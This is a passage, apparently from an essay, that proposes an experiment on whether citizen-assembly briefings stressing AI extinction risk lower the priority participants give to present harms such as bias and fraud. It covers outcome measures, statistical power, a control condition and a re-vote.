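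| Up to five recommendations from each group | Fewer concern present harms, according to readers who don't know which briefing the group had |
| The same 100 points three months later | The gap between the two versions remains |

If the ratings matched but the points and recommendations differed, the results would support both Hoes and Gilardi's claim that people still care about present harms and the critics' claim that the briefing changed what the assembly asked for.

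Members of a group influence one another, so 600 participants provide less information than 600 independent answers would. If that influence is modest and people's allocations typically vary by about 20 points, the experiment could reliably detect a shift of about six points in the share given to present harms. A smaller shift would probably have little effect on a real assembly's outcome.

The groups that hear more about extinction also hear less about bias and fraud, so a difference could come from either change. This doesn't matter for judging a sponsor, because a sponsor's briefing would make both changes at once. To separate the two effects, organisers could add thirty groups that spend the four disputed hours on something else, such as AI in medicine. If those groups also neglected present harms, the cause would be the reduced time on bias and fraud, not the talk of extinction.

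After the vote, each of the original groups could study the other version and vote again. This would be fairer to the participants, because they would all see both cases. It would also show whether people change their recommendations once they hear what a one-sided briefing left out.
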